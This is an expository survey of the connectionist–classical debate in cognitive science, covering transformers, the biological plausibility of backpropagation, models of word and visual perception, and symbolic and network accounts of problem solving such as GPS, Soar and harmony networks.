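Recurrent networks have connections that loop back. The psycholinguist Jeffrey Elman used a version that saves the activations of its hidden units after each word and feeds them back in with the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elman trained such a network in 1991 to predict the next word in sentences built from a vocabulary of 23 words. In some, such as "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats … runs", the verb had to agree with "man", not the nearer plurals. After intensive training, the network activated the units for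 all the grammatical next words, and only those, even in sentences it had not seen. In other recurrent networks, units excite and inhibit one another in both directions until their activations stop changing. The network then settles on the state that best fits many constraints at once, a process called constraint satisfaction.

A transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each position in a text and uses an operation called attention to move information between positions. Each position produces three lists of numbers: a query, which works like a search term; a key, which works like a label; and a value, which is the content to pass on. The network scores how well the query at one position matches the key at each of the others, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and combines the values in those proportions. In Elman's sentence, the position just before the verb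 can draw directly on "man", whereas a recurrent network has to carry that information through every word in between.

Training sets the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, but the proportions depend on the particular text. Griffiths and colleagues compare this to the way a symbolic computer uses one item in memory to look up another, and argue that it lets transformers recombine what they have learned. A transformer is still a network of units and weights trained with backpropagation, typically to predict the next word or part of a word. Modern language models have up to trillions of weights and learn from trillions of words and word fragments. They can also learn a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to the weights.

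### The claimed advantages

Connectionists in the 1980s argued that networks were better models of the mind than symbol systems because networks tolerate damage, work fast and resemble the brain. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that each of these advantages concerned how the brain implements a mind, not what kind of mind it implements.

A large network that loses some units usually still gives sensible but less accurate answers. This is called graceful degradation, and brain damage often has similar effects. A symbol system can fail more abruptly. If the addition system lost its CARRY rule, it would give 75 for 47 + 38, although it would still get 42 + 31 right.

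Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a symbol system could also survive damage if it spread each symbol over a wide area of physical memory. A network's representations are safe from a local injury only if its units are spread out in the brain, and connectionist models seldom specify where the units are. To withstand damage, a network must also share its work among many units. If the XOR network lost its AND unit, for example, it would compute OR and always give the wrong answer for 1, 1.

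This answer shows that the classical account is compatible with graceful degradation but doesn't explain why it occurs. Networks with highly distributed representations degrade gracefully because of how they store knowledge, whereas the classical theorist has to add an assumption about storage. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to the same kind of addition when connectionists proposed building networks that happened to represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

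Graceful degradation can also mean that a person who meets an unfamiliar task does something reasonable instead of giving up. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a symbol system's rules could apply by degrees, and pointed out that some connectionist models of the time failed in quite unnatural ways when given incomplete information.

Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, yet people recognise a word or a face in well under a second. The brain therefore has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence, whereas a conventional program for such a task might need thousands or millions. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used this "hundred-step" limit to argue that the brain must carry out many steps at once, as networks do.

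Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the limit rules out only the absurd idea that the brain runs programs the way an electronic computer does. Symbolic processes can also run in parallel, and nobody was sure that a neuron's firing was the right unit for counting steps. They accepted that if one problem takes people longer than another, the difference is evidence about the procedure people use.

They are right that the limit does not favour networks over every symbol system, but it does constrain psychological theories. In Anderson's theory, applying a rule takes a tenth of a second or less, enough for at most about ten neural steps. In that time the brain would have to compare thousands of rules with the contents of working memory. Production systems can meet the limit only by assuming that the brain makes these comparisons in parallel.

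Connectionist networks resemble the brain in some ways. Their units add up inputs and respond, roughly as neurons do, and learning changes the connections between them. Fodor and Pylyshyn cautioned against inferring much about the mind from this resemblance, because the different levels of a system seldom look alike. Rocks consist of protons and other particles, for example, but geology does not resemble particle physics. They cited the Roman poet Lucretius, who supposed that atoms must hold together with hooks and eyes because larger objects do. They accepted that the brain's layout might matter more for early vision and the control of movement, but saw no reason to expect it to shape abstract reasoning.

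Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that most connectionist models are theories of thinking, because the units in them stand for things. Their replies remove some reasons for believing these models, but Fodor and Pylyshyn needed a separate argument, about "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", to show that the models are wrong.

### Could the brain learn by backpropagation?

Connectionist networks resemble the brain least in how they learn. In the XOR example, backpropagation calculated the AND unit's error using the weight of −2 on its connection to the output unit. A synapse carries signals mainly in one direction, so the brain would need a second connection to bring the error back. The two connections would need equal weights, even as learning changed them. The neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg identified this "weight transport" problem in 1987, and Francis Crick raised it again in 1989. According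 to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), two-way connections are more common in the cortex than chance would predict, but many neurons lack them, and where they exist their strengths and signs do not match precisely.

Rumelhart and colleagues presented backpropagation's use of only locally available information at each unit as a merit. This is true if the units it feeds send back their errors. But synapses seem to change according to the activity of the two neurons they join, perhaps together with a chemical signal that reaches many cells at once, and neither provides the error backpropagation requires. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) treats this as the most important biological constraint. It adds that neurons communicate in spikes, which lack the smooth response the calculation needs. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) objects that backpropagation also separates learning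 from ordinary processing, which the brain probably does not do.

Researchers have proposed many substitutes for backpropagation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that networks could learn even when errors travelled back through fixed random connections. Another method keeps the forward and return weights alike by changing both by the same amount while their old values fade. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) points out that this still leaves it unclear how noisy brain tissue could make the two changes equal. No substitute yet matches backpropagation across large networks and many kinds of task.

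Some recent proposals place the error signal inside single neurons. A cortical neuron receives many of its signals from later stages of processing on its outermost dendrites, the branches farthest from the cell body, so errors could arrive there without mixing with the input. The algorithm in *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* computes an error in these branches as the difference between excitation from later stages and inhibition from nearby cells.

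Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, looked for error signals specific to individual neurons in six mice. They connected two groups of four or five neurons in each mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the stripes towards an angle that earned a reward, and activity in the other turned them away. In all six mice, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful group when the error was shrinking and in the unhelpful group when it was growing. If the brain broadcast the same error signal to every neuron, the dendrites in both groups should have responded alike. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that dampen the dendrites, the difference between the groups disappeared and the mice learned poorly.

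Francioni and colleagues' results are good evidence that neurons can receive error signals suited to their own role in a task, as backpropagation requires. But the signals tracked changes in the error, not its size, so the results are not evidence for backpropagation itself. They also leave open whether the signals change synapses or only affect activity at the time.

Even if a brain could compute the errors that training requires, it would have to learn from far fewer examples than most networks do. Training a network often takes hundreds of thousands of rounds of weight adjustment, whereas a child who sees a Segway once and hears its name can recognise the next one. This is a bigger problem for models of how children learn than for models of how adults think, because the weights in a model of adult thought might have come about in some other way.

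## Perception

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that the brain's layout might matter more for early vision than for abstract reasoning, so connectionism ought to be well suited to explaining perception. But the classical account also has a theory of perception, whose central idea predates the computer.

### Perception as inference

The image on the retina does not determine what is in front of the eye. An ellipse in the image could come from a round coin tilted away from the viewer or from an oval seen face on. In the nineteenth century, the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that people resolve such ambiguities by "unconscious inference". A disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a hollow, as if the viewer had assumed that light comes from above and inferred the shape from the shading.

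Classical theorists treat such inferences as computations that turn a description of the image into a structured description of the scene. In *Vision*, Marr proposed a sequence of three descriptions. The primal sketch records the edges, bars and blobs in the image. The 2½-D sketch records the distance and slant of each visible patch of surface relative to the viewer. The 3-D model describes shapes by their parts, independently of viewpoint. It might represent a human body as cylinders for the trunk, head and limbs, with the arm dividing into upper arm, forearm and hand. Like a mental sentence, this description contains simpler descriptions that can also occur in others.

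Each step relies on assumptions about the physical world. To recover depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes, Marr and Poggio assumed that each point in an image lies at only one depth and that depth mostly changes smoothly. Their 1976 procedure was a network in which units for the same depth at neighbouring points excited one another, and units for different depths at the same point inhibited one another. So a theory can describe perception as inference even when a network carries out that inference.

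In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that modules carry out perception. These are fast, automatic, specialised systems that have no access to the person's general beliefs. For example, two equal lines look unequal if one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails, even to someone who has just measured them. The module passes its description of the lines to central reasoning, where the person can draw on everything they know and conclude that the lines are equal.

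The psychologist Jerome Bruner had drawn the opposite conclusion from Helmholtz's idea that perceiving is inferring. He reasoned that a person's needs and expectations can serve as premises too. Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?*, recounts that a 1947 paper by Bruner inspired about 300 experiments in the following decade. In one, poor children overestimated the size of coins compared with richer children. In another, people had to look much longer to recognise an anomalous playing card, such as a black ace of hearts, than a normal one.

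### The interactive activation model

Connectionists agreed with Bruner that knowledge influences perception, but they explained that influence by spreading activation instead of reasoning. *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981) described a network that reads four-letter words. At the lowest level, feature units register whether each of 14 possible line segments is present or absent. Above them, each of the four letter positions has its own set of letter units. The top level has 1,179 word units, one for each word in the network's vocabulary.

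Units that support each other's interpretation have excitatory links, and units that conflict have inhibitory ones:

- Features to letters: 0.005 if the letter has the feature and −0.15 if it does not, so one mismatch outweighs every possible match.
- Letters to words: 0.07 if the word has that letter in that position and −0.04 if it does not.
- Words to other words: −0.21, because only one word can be in one place.
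- Words to letters: 0.30 for each letter the word contains.

Activations range from −0.2 to 1 and decay towards a resting level on every cycle. Common words have a slightly higher resting level than rare ones.

Suppose the display is WORK, but the visible features of the last letter fit both K and R. The units for W, O and R in the first three positions quickly become active. In the last position, the activation of K and R rises slowly, while that of D falls because some of the visible features conflict with it. The unit for "work" rises because it fits everything in the display. The unit for "word" also rises at first because it fits the first three letters.

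By about the fourth cycle "work" is active enough to excite its own letters, including the final K. No English word is spelled WORR, so the final R gets no such support and K becomes more active than R. K in turn excites the words that contain it. The units for "weak" and "wear" had been falling together, but after about nine cycles this support gives "weak" a slight advantage. "Work" also inhibits "word" and pushes it below its resting level. Within 40 cycles "work" reaches an activation of about 0.8, K approaches the same value, and R levels off well below it. Feedback from the word units has identified the letter, although no part of the network compared the hypotheses.

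### The word superiority effect

McClelland and Rumelhart built the model to explain why people identify letters more accurately in words than alone or in jumbled strings. Psychologists had known since the 1880s that words help, but viewers might only have been guessing the letters they missed. In 1969 Gerald Reicher published an experiment that controlled for such guessing. Viewers briefly saw a word such as WORD, a single letter such as D, or a string of four unrelated letters. A pattern then covered the display, and viewers chose which of two letters, for example D or K, had been in a given position. WORD and WORK are both words, so knowing the first three letters did not help viewers choose.

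According to *Processes in Word Recognition* (Wheeler, 1970), Reicher's viewers were right about 8 percentage points more often with words than with single letters or unrelated strings. They did not know in advance which position he would test, so they saw any of the four letters in a word better than a single letter on its own. Wheeler tested five other explanations, including a bias towards common words, uncertainty about where a single letter would appear, and interference from the two choice letters. None accounted for the effect, and the advantage for words averaged 10 points.

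McClelland and Rumelhart's model explains the effect by feedback. The covering pattern replaces the features of the display and drives the activation of the letter units back down. By then, feedback has already raised the activation of letters in a word to a higher level, so the network is more likely to register them. The table compares the model with experiments that McClelland ran with James Johnston in the 1970s. In the 1973 experiment, number signs surrounded the single letters, as in #E##.

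| What viewers saw | People, % correct | Model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1973, bright display, then a pattern: letter in a word | 80 | 81 |
| Same conditions: single letter | 65 | 66 |
| 1973, dim display, then a blank field: letter in a word | 78 | 78 |
| Same conditions: single letter | 73 | 68 |
| 1977, bright display, then a pattern: letter in a word | 80 | 80 |
| Same conditions: letter in a pronounceable non-word | 78 | 78 |
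| Same conditions: single letter | 66 | 67 |

The result for pronounceable non-words is the most interesting for the debate about rules. The model contains no spelling rules, though a classical theorist might explain the result by saying that readers know the spelling rules of English and that MAVE obeys them. A word unit that shares three letters with the display receives three excitatory signals and one inhibitory one, or 3 × 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.17 times the letters' activation. A word unit that shares only one letter receives 0.07 − 3 × 0.04 = −0.05 times that activation. So MAVE activates 16 words, including "have", "gave" and "save", which together strengthen its letters.

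The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because McClelland and Rumelhart searched at length for connection strengths that would reproduce these experiments. They did then keep the strengths fixed and vary only the quality and timing of the display. New experiments provided a better test. If similarity to known words matters and pronounceability does not, some unpronounceable strings should help too. Rumelhart and McClelland (1982) found that carefully chosen strings of consonants helped a good deal more than others.

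Other results fit less well. Before showing the two choices, Mezrich had viewers say aloud what they had seen, and they then did better with single letters than with words. This suggests that the word advantage comes partly from what people retain until they choose. The psychologist Dominic Massaro pointed out that the original model combined context with visual evidence in a way that did not match people's responses, though simpler statistical models did. McClelland showed in 1991 that adding random variation to the network's processing removed this problem.

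The model is also an odd example of connectionism. It doesn't learn, because its connection strengths are set by hand, and it uses one unit for each word instead of distributed representations. Symbols are supposed to be reusable, but this network has a separate T for each position in a word and would have to learn about each one separately.

### The Necker cube

A line drawing of a transparent cube, called a Necker cube after the Swiss scientist who described it in 1832, can look like a cube facing left or one facing right. People see one or the other and hardly ever a mixture. Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, in *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, built a small network that behaves the same way.

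The network has 16 units, eight for each view, and each unit stands for an interpretation of one corner, such as "front, lower left". Each unit excites the three units for neighbouring corners in the same view. It inhibits two units in the other view, one that stands for a different interpretation of the same corner of the drawing and one that assigns the same label to a different corner. Two inhibitory signals exactly cancel three excitatory ones, and each unit also receives a weak input from the drawing.

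All 16 units are off at first, and the network updates one randomly chosen unit at a time. The drawing turns on the first unit, which makes its neighbours more likely to come on and its competitors less likely. Soon all eight units for one view are on and all eight for the other are off. The units have 65,536 possible on-off combinations, but with weak input the network settles into only two, one for each view.

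John Hopfield's work of 1982 explains why. One can score any state of such a network by how well it satisfies the constraints in its links:

G = Σ wᵢⱼaᵢaⱼ + Σ inputᵢaᵢ

The first sum multiplies the activations of each linked pair of units by the weight between them, counting each pair once. The second adds up the outside input to the active units. Hopfield showed that if links are equally strong in both directions and units change one at a time, G never goes down. Suppose the excitatory links have a weight of 2, the inhibitory links −3, and the outside input is 0.5. A complete cube has 12 active links and 8 active units, so it scores 12 × 2 + 8 × 0.5 = 28. An impossible cube with two front faces scores only 8. With strong input, the network occasionally settles into the impossible cube, because from there no change to a single unit raises the score.

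Each view is a whole interpretation that no single unit determines, which makes the network a good illustration of constraint satisfaction. It models people poorly in one respect, because it stays in the view it settles on. People keep switching between the two views, as *necker cube*, a later simulation of the same figure, points out. Reproducing the switching requires some addition to the network, such as units that tire. Rumelhart and colleagues presented their network as an illustration, not as a serious account of how people see the cube.

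### Does knowledge reach early perception?

A sealed-off module would seem to rule out word units strengthening letter units. Pylyshyn defended the modular view for what he called early vision, the part of vision that produces a description of the three-dimensional surfaces in view. He argued that beliefs can direct attention to a place or object before this stage and affect how a person identifies the object after it, but cannot change the early description itself in a way that makes sense given those beliefs.

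Pylyshyn did not deny Bruner's results. People may well take longer to recognise a black ace of hearts because they have trouble matching it to memory, even though they see its shape and colour normally. Nor did he deny that one part of an image can influence how the visual system interprets another. Early vision also includes assumptions about optics and geometry, but these are fixed, so telling someone that the light comes from below does not give the visual system a new premise.

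This makes the thesis harder to refute, since a defender can place almost any effect of knowledge before or after early vision. Moore (1999), in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception*, objected that early vision is at best one component of perception, so perception as a whole could depend on knowledge even if Pylyshyn is right about early vision. The word superiority effect does not decide the matter either, because Fodor allowed that a language module could contain its own dictionary, and feedback from words to letters would then stay inside the module.

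The dispute over speech has been sharper because the two sides agreed on what would count as evidence. Listeners tend to hear a sound halfway between G and K as G before "-ift" and as K before "-iss", since "gift" and "kiss" are words. TRACE, an interactive activation model of speech that McClelland and Elman published in 1986, explains this by having words feed activation back to sounds. In *Merging information in speech recognition* (2000), Dennis Norris, James McQueen and Anne Cutler argued that such feedback is never necessary, because the word level already receives all the evidence about the sounds. They also argued that it can do harm, since it could make a listener mishear a mispronounced word as correct. In their model, Merge, activation flows only upwards, and a separate decision stage combines information about sounds and words when an experimenter asks which sound the listener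 heard.

Appelbaum (2000), in *Merging Information Versus Speech Recognition*, replied that Merge is not a sealed-off system, because knowledge of words affects its decisions about sounds, and that by its designers' own account the data it explains are not about speech recognition proper. Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2000) maintained in *Feedback on feedback on feedback* that Merge was still the simpler theory.

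A better test is whether the restored sound affects something that happens automatically afterwards. Listeners adjust for the way neighbouring sounds blur together, so a sound halfway between T and K seems more like K after "s" than after "sh". In 1988 Elman and McClelland replaced the last sound of "Christmas" and "foolish" with a sound midway between "s" and "sh". Listeners still heard an ambiguous next word as "capes" more often after "Christmas" and as "tapes" more often after "foolish". Mark Pitt and McQueen argued in 1998 that this happened because of how often particular sounds follow one another, and that it did not require knowledge of whole words. In 2021 Sahil Luthra, James Magnuson and colleagues tested their recordings in advance to check that each part of the effect was reliable, then found the adjustment in 40 listeners and again in 40 more. Their result is good evidence for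 feedback in speech, but it does not show that a person's general beliefs affect early vision.

### Object files

Even if perception works by settling into a stable state, that state might have the structure of a symbol. Supporters of the language of thought hypothesis find their best evidence for this in how people track objects. In 1992 Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that the visual system opens a temporary "object file" for each object, which follows the object as it moves and collects information about it.

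In one set of experiments, a viewer sees two frames, each containing a letter. The letters vanish and the empty frames move to new positions. A single letter then appears in one of the frames, and the viewer names it as quickly as possible. People are faster if the letter first appeared in that frame than if it appeared in the other one. Familiarity cannot explain the difference, because they had seen the letter in either case. Location cannot explain it either, because the frames have moved. The visual system must have kept a record of which letter was in which frame.

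Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that these records have a sentence-like form, with one part that picks out an object and others that ascribe properties to it. They cite a 2000 study by Robert Gordon and David Irwin, which found that the benefit survived when a word was followed by a picture of the thing it named. So the file can record what kind of thing an object is, as well as how it looks. People can also forget an object's colour while remembering its orientation, as one would expect if the file stored the two separately. If the file were a single picture-like image, people would tend to forget both together.

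Connectionists can answer that the experiments show what the visual system tracks but not how it does so. In 1981, Christoph von der Malsburg suggested that a network could link an object's properties by timing. Units for "red" and "square" would fire in step, and units for "blue" and "circle" would fire in step at other moments. A more recent design, slot attention, has a fixed number of slots that compete for parts of an image, and it can learn to give each object its own slot without labelled objects. Classicists reply that a slot is just an object file. This reply has some force, but each slot holds a pattern of activation that need not divide neatly into separate symbols for colour and shape.

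People also sometimes assign a feature to the wrong object, which a system of object files would seem to rule out. In 1982, Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed coloured letters to people whose attention was partly elsewhere, and the viewers sometimes reported a letter in the colour of its neighbour. Treisman concluded that early vision registers colours and shapes separately and that attention joins them. On this view, a slower process builds object files after perception has begun.

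Coco, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross‐Linguistic Coordination of Overt Attention and Speech Production*, looked for a compositional "language of vision" in eye movements. They tracked the gaze of English, Portuguese and Japanese speakers who were describing objects in photographs of indoor scenes. Speakers whose descriptions had similar meanings looked around the scenes in similar ways, even if they spoke different languages. Similar grammar mattered less, and only early in sentence planning, among speakers of the same language describing the same scene. These results suggest that where people look depends on what they mean to say, whatever their language's word order. They provide little evidence about the format of the underlying representations, which Coco and colleagues allow may be symbolic or subsymbolic.

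### Binding errors in vision networks

Networks trained on images and text together now produce and describe scenes that nobody has photographed. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of a picture of a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. They also report that such networks are about as good as people at checking whether a generated picture matches its description.

Networks' remaining failures often concern which property belongs to which object. A network asked for a red cube and a blue sphere may draw a blue cube. Griffiths and colleagues found that networks also had trouble when a description combined many properties or called for a statistically rare combination. If a representation only adds up features, a red cube with a blue sphere and a blue cube with a red sphere both give red + blue + cube + sphere. To tell them apart, a network must also represent which color goes with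 which shape.

Declan Campbell and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explains why vision-language models of the time could describe complicated photographs yet miscount a handful of simple shapes. The models' errors resembled those people make when judging a display at a glance. People can avoid these errors by attending to one object at a time, but the models processed the whole image at once.

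In 2025 Rim Assouel, Campbell and Taylor Webb looked inside such models and found that they link an object's features through an internal index of its position that works the same way whatever the features are. When the models confused the properties of two objects, the researchers could trace the mistake to a failure of this indexing. The indexes, which nobody had built in, pick out an object without describing it, as an object file does. These studies used models released by 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such errors.

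## Problem solving

People recognise a word in a fraction of a second, and a network that settles into a stable state can explain much of how they do it. Solving a puzzle may take ten minutes and dozens of steps, many of which the solver can describe. Newell and Simon developed their theory of thinking largely by studying such puzzles.

### Search through a problem space

In Newell and Simon's theory, a problem has a start state, a test for the goal, and a set of permitted moves. Solving it means finding moves that lead from the start to a state that passes the test. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the start state is a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom, and the goal is to have the whole stack on another peg. The solver moves one disk at a time and may never put a disk on a smaller one. With three disks, there are 27 possible arrangements, and the shortest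 solution takes seven moves.

*Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell's 1971 summary of their research, calls a person's mental version of a problem a problem space. A person can visit only about ten states a minute, so a space with a few thousand states is effectively infinite, and the space for chess may have 10¹²⁰. People therefore need heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which moves to try. Using heuristics, the Logic Theorist typically found its harder proofs after searching about 50 branches, whereas brute force would have meant examining a number of possibilities hundreds of digits long.

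The simplest heuristic is hill climbing, in which the solver always chooses a move that leads closer to the goal. It fails on the Tower of Hanoi, because the solver sometimes has to take a disk off the target peg. Means-ends analysis works better. The solver compares the current state with the goal, finds an important difference, and chooses a move that would remove it. If something blocks that move, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal, which the solver treats in the same way. Newell and Simon built this procedure into a program called the General Problem Solver.

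In the Tower of Hanoi, the most important difference is the largest disk not yet in place. A disk can move only when all the smaller disks are on the remaining peg, so the subgoal is to move them there. The table shows how the method moves a large (L), a medium (M) and a small (S) disk from peg A to peg C. The solver works on the newest goal and drops it once a move achieves it.

| Move | Pegs before the move | Goals, newest last | Disk moved |
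|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: L, M, S | L to C; M to B; S to C | S to C |
| 2 | A: L, M; C: S | L to C; M to B | M to B |
| 3 | A: L; B: M; C: S | L to C; S to B | S to B |
| 4 | A: L; B: M, S | L to C | L to C |
| 5 | B: M, S; C: L | M to C; S to A | S to A |
| 6 | A: S; B: M; C: L | M to C | M to C |
| 7 | A: S; C: L, M | S to C | S to C |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi adds a level of subgoals and roughly doubles the number of moves. Simon and Newell reported that most people find the five-disk puzzle very difficult, although it has only 243 arrangements, and that larger ones are almost unsolvable until people discover the right heuristic. They attributed such limits to a short-term memory that holds only a few symbols. People seem to store subgoals less reliably than a computer's goal stack, which never loses an entry. In 2001 Anderson and Scott Douglass found that people trained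 to solve the puzzle through subgoals had trouble when they needed to retrieve an earlier one, as expected if subgoals were ordinary memories.

### Thinking aloud

Newell and Simon wanted their theory to reproduce the steps people take as well as the answers they reach, so they recorded people thinking aloud. One of their puzzles was the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5.

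In the ones column, 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O, so E must be 9 with a carry coming in, because 0 is already taken. The tens column adds L + L and the carried 1, so R is odd. The leftmost column adds 5, G and a carried 1 to make R, so R is at least 7. Since 9 is taken, R must be 7, which makes G 1. Similar reasoning gives A = 4 and L = 8. Only 2, 3 and 6 remain for O, B and N, and the only arrangement that works is O = 2, B = 3 and N = 6. The sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

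There are 362,880 ways to assign the nine remaining digits to the nine remaining letters. Trying them all at five a minute would take weeks, yet many people finish within ten minutes. Simon and Newell reported that people who solve the puzzle assign the digits in roughly the same order: T, then E and R, then A and L, then G, then N and B, and finally O. A solver who always works on the column with the fewest unknowns, and who can do only one thing at a time, would have to follow roughly this order.

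*Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) describes how researchers coded the session of one person, Subject 3. They taped the session, noted when the subject wrote something, and divided the transcript into segments by topic. From the transcript they worked out what kinds of thing the subject could know, such as "D is 5", and four operations that produced new knowledge, such as working out what a column implies. They then drew the session as a graph, with states of knowledge as nodes and operations as links. Finally, they wrote if-then rules that would choose the same operations. For example, under one rule, if a letter's value has been discovered, the next step is to find a column to work on and process it.

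The test was whether these rules, run as a program, retraced the subject's steps. A good match covers many steps with few rules. The simplified rules that Waterman and Newell published as an illustration reproduce the opening steps, but reproducing the subject's return to a column already dealt with would take further rules. The program was also tested against the same transcript that had suggested its rules. Predicting how the same person solved a new puzzle would have been a fairer test.

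In *The Problems with Problem Solving*, Ohlsson (2012) argues that researchers largely abandoned Newell and Simon's method of inferring people's strategies from what they said while solving problems, because it offered no systematic way to combine results from many people and because the search for general strategies failed. Ohlsson still regards heuristic search as the centre of what psychologists know about how people solve unfamiliar problems, but calls the theory "seriously incomplete".

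The order in which solvers find the digits is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes mostly from the puzzle. Any solver who avoids guessing would find T before O. Chess provides a better test. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that players follow one line of moves to a position they can judge, then return to the position on the board and start on another line. Nothing in chess requires this. A program called MATER kept a list of promising positions and always continued from the best one, which appeared to be considerably more efficient. Simon and Newell attributed the difference to people's short-term memory, which is too small to hold such a list. Their theory therefore explains why people use the less efficient method, which the demands of the game alone would not explain.

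### How Soar learns from subgoals

The production system Soar stores the result of a solved subgoal as a rule, whereas the General Problem Solver keeps nothing from it. Suppose a Soar system is solving the three-disk Tower of Hanoi, and its existing rules propose moving the small disk to peg B or peg C without favouring either. In Soar, this is called an impasse. The system sets up a subgoal of choosing between the moves and tries each one in a separate workspace, without touching the real disks. It finds that moving to C leads to the shorter solution, so it returns to the original problem with that choice.

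Soar then works back through the trials to find which facts about the original situation the choice depended on. It creates a new rule with those facts as its condition and the choice as its action, replacing the particular disks and pegs with variables. This process is called chunking. The next time such a situation arises, the rule fires without an impasse or a search.

Chunking gives the classical account a theory of expertise, in which practice gradually replaces search with recognition. It also fits the fact that gains from practice are large at first and then shrink, because the system learns rules for the most common situations early. But Milind Tambe, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom showed in 1990 that some of the new rules took so much work to match against memory that the system ran more slowly than it had without them. Chunking also cannot help when the system has no way of solving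 a subgoal, so it does not explain how anyone comes to see a problem in a new way.

### Settling on an answer

A connectionist can describe a problem as a pattern with some parts missing. The facts in the question fix the activations of certain units, and the network solves the problem by settling on the values of the remaining units that best satisfy the constraints in its connections. *A Parallel Model of Sequential Problem Solving* (Riley and Smolensky, 1984) describes such a network, built to answer a question about electricity. Two resistors, R₁ and R₂, are connected in series to a battery. If R₂ increases while R₁ and the battery's voltage stay the same, what happens to the total resistance, the current, and the voltage across each resistor?

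The network represents seven quantities: the current, three voltages and three resistances. Each has two units, one for whether it changes and one for whether it goes up. Another 65 units each stand for a combination of changes that one of five laws allows, such as "current down, R₁ the same, voltage across R₁ down". Ohm's law, that voltage is current times resistance, counts as three of the five, one for each resistor and one for the whole circuit. The other two are that the voltages across the two resistors add up to the battery's voltage and that the two resistances add up to the total resistance. Each law allows 13 of the 27 possible combinations of up, down and same.

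Each state of the network has a score called harmony, which is similar to the score G in the Necker cube network. An active physics unit changes the harmony by the degree to which the current values match its combination, minus a constant, k. A rough match is enough to raise the harmony if k is low, but only an exact match does so if k is close to 1.

At first, the known quantities are set to their values, the unknown ones are set to random values, and all the physics units are off. The network then updates its units one at a time. It is more likely to move to states of higher harmony, but a setting called temperature determines how random its moves are. The temperature starts high and falls, while k rises, so rough matches can influence the early stages. By the end, the network should have settled on the right answer, with five physics units on, one for each law.

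In 28 of 30 runs, the network correctly answered that total resistance and the voltage across R₂ rise, while the current and the voltage across R₁ fall. When Riley and Smolensky averaged the runs, total resistance settled first, followed by current, voltage across R₁ and voltage across R₂, although the first two settled at almost the same time. A production system that solved the same problem with four if-then rules drew its conclusions in the same order. Nothing in the network specifies this order. Total resistance settles early because the question fixes both resistances that determine it, and its value then helps to fix the current.

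This result weakens the argument from DONALD + GERALD. If a network that updates on many constraints at once can reach its conclusions in the order a rule-follower would, a fixed order of conclusions does not show that the solver applies rules one at a time.

Smolensky later made the stronger claim that the network will always answer correctly if the problem is well posed and the network has unlimited time. It then behaves as if it contained the laws of physics. If time is limited or the problem is not well posed, it still gives a sensible answer. When a question contradicts itself, the network satisfies as many of the laws as it can, and when a question leaves something out, it settles on one of the consistent answers.

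The guarantee is weaker than it seems, because an exhaustive search with unlimited time would also find the right answer. The network made 40,000 updates, about 500 for each unit, to choose among only 81 possible combinations of values for its four unknown quantities. Its behaviour on badly posed questions is more impressive, since the production system would need extra rules to do as well. But Riley and Smolensky wired in the physics by hand, and the network can deal with only one circuit. It needs three copies of Ohm's law because it cannot represent the law once and apply it to different resistors. They called the difficulty of manipulating symbols the approach's most serious disadvantage, and suggested that a production system might coordinate several such networks. They hoped this system would itself turn out to be a network described at a higher level.

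They also proposed two ways to test the model on people. People who must answer very quickly might not have time to use the laws consciously, and electronics experts without formal schooling might not use the laws at all. In either case, their errors should resemble the network's.

### Symbols on paper

Rumelhart and colleagues accepted that much thinking is sequential. A network might take a few tenths of a second to settle and then stay in the same state for about half a second, so anything that takes several seconds must involve a series of states. They had to explain what moves the network from one state to the next.

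Rumelhart and colleagues explained problem solving partly by the fact that actions change the world, and the changed world gives a network a new input. To illustrate this, they built a network of 67 units that plays noughts and crosses. Some units detect lines in which either player has two pieces, and these strongly excite the unit for the move that would complete or block the line. After each move, the opponent's reply provides a new board. They then connected the network to a near copy of itself that predicted the opponent's replies. Each network's output fed the other, so the pair could play a whole game without a board. They suggested that people think ahead in a similar way, by using a mental model in place of the world.

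Formal reasoning takes more than pattern recognition, because hardly anyone can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer. But people can learn to write one number under the other and to see that the first step is to write a 6 below the 3 and the 2. Once the 6 is on the page, they can see the next step. Each step is pattern recognition, and the paper stores the results. Rumelhart and colleagues thought this was the main kind of symbol processing people can do. In their view, people who work without paper imagine what they would have written or drawn. For example, to work out what follows from "All A are B" and "No C are B", they might picture a circle for A inside a circle for B, with a circle for C outside both.

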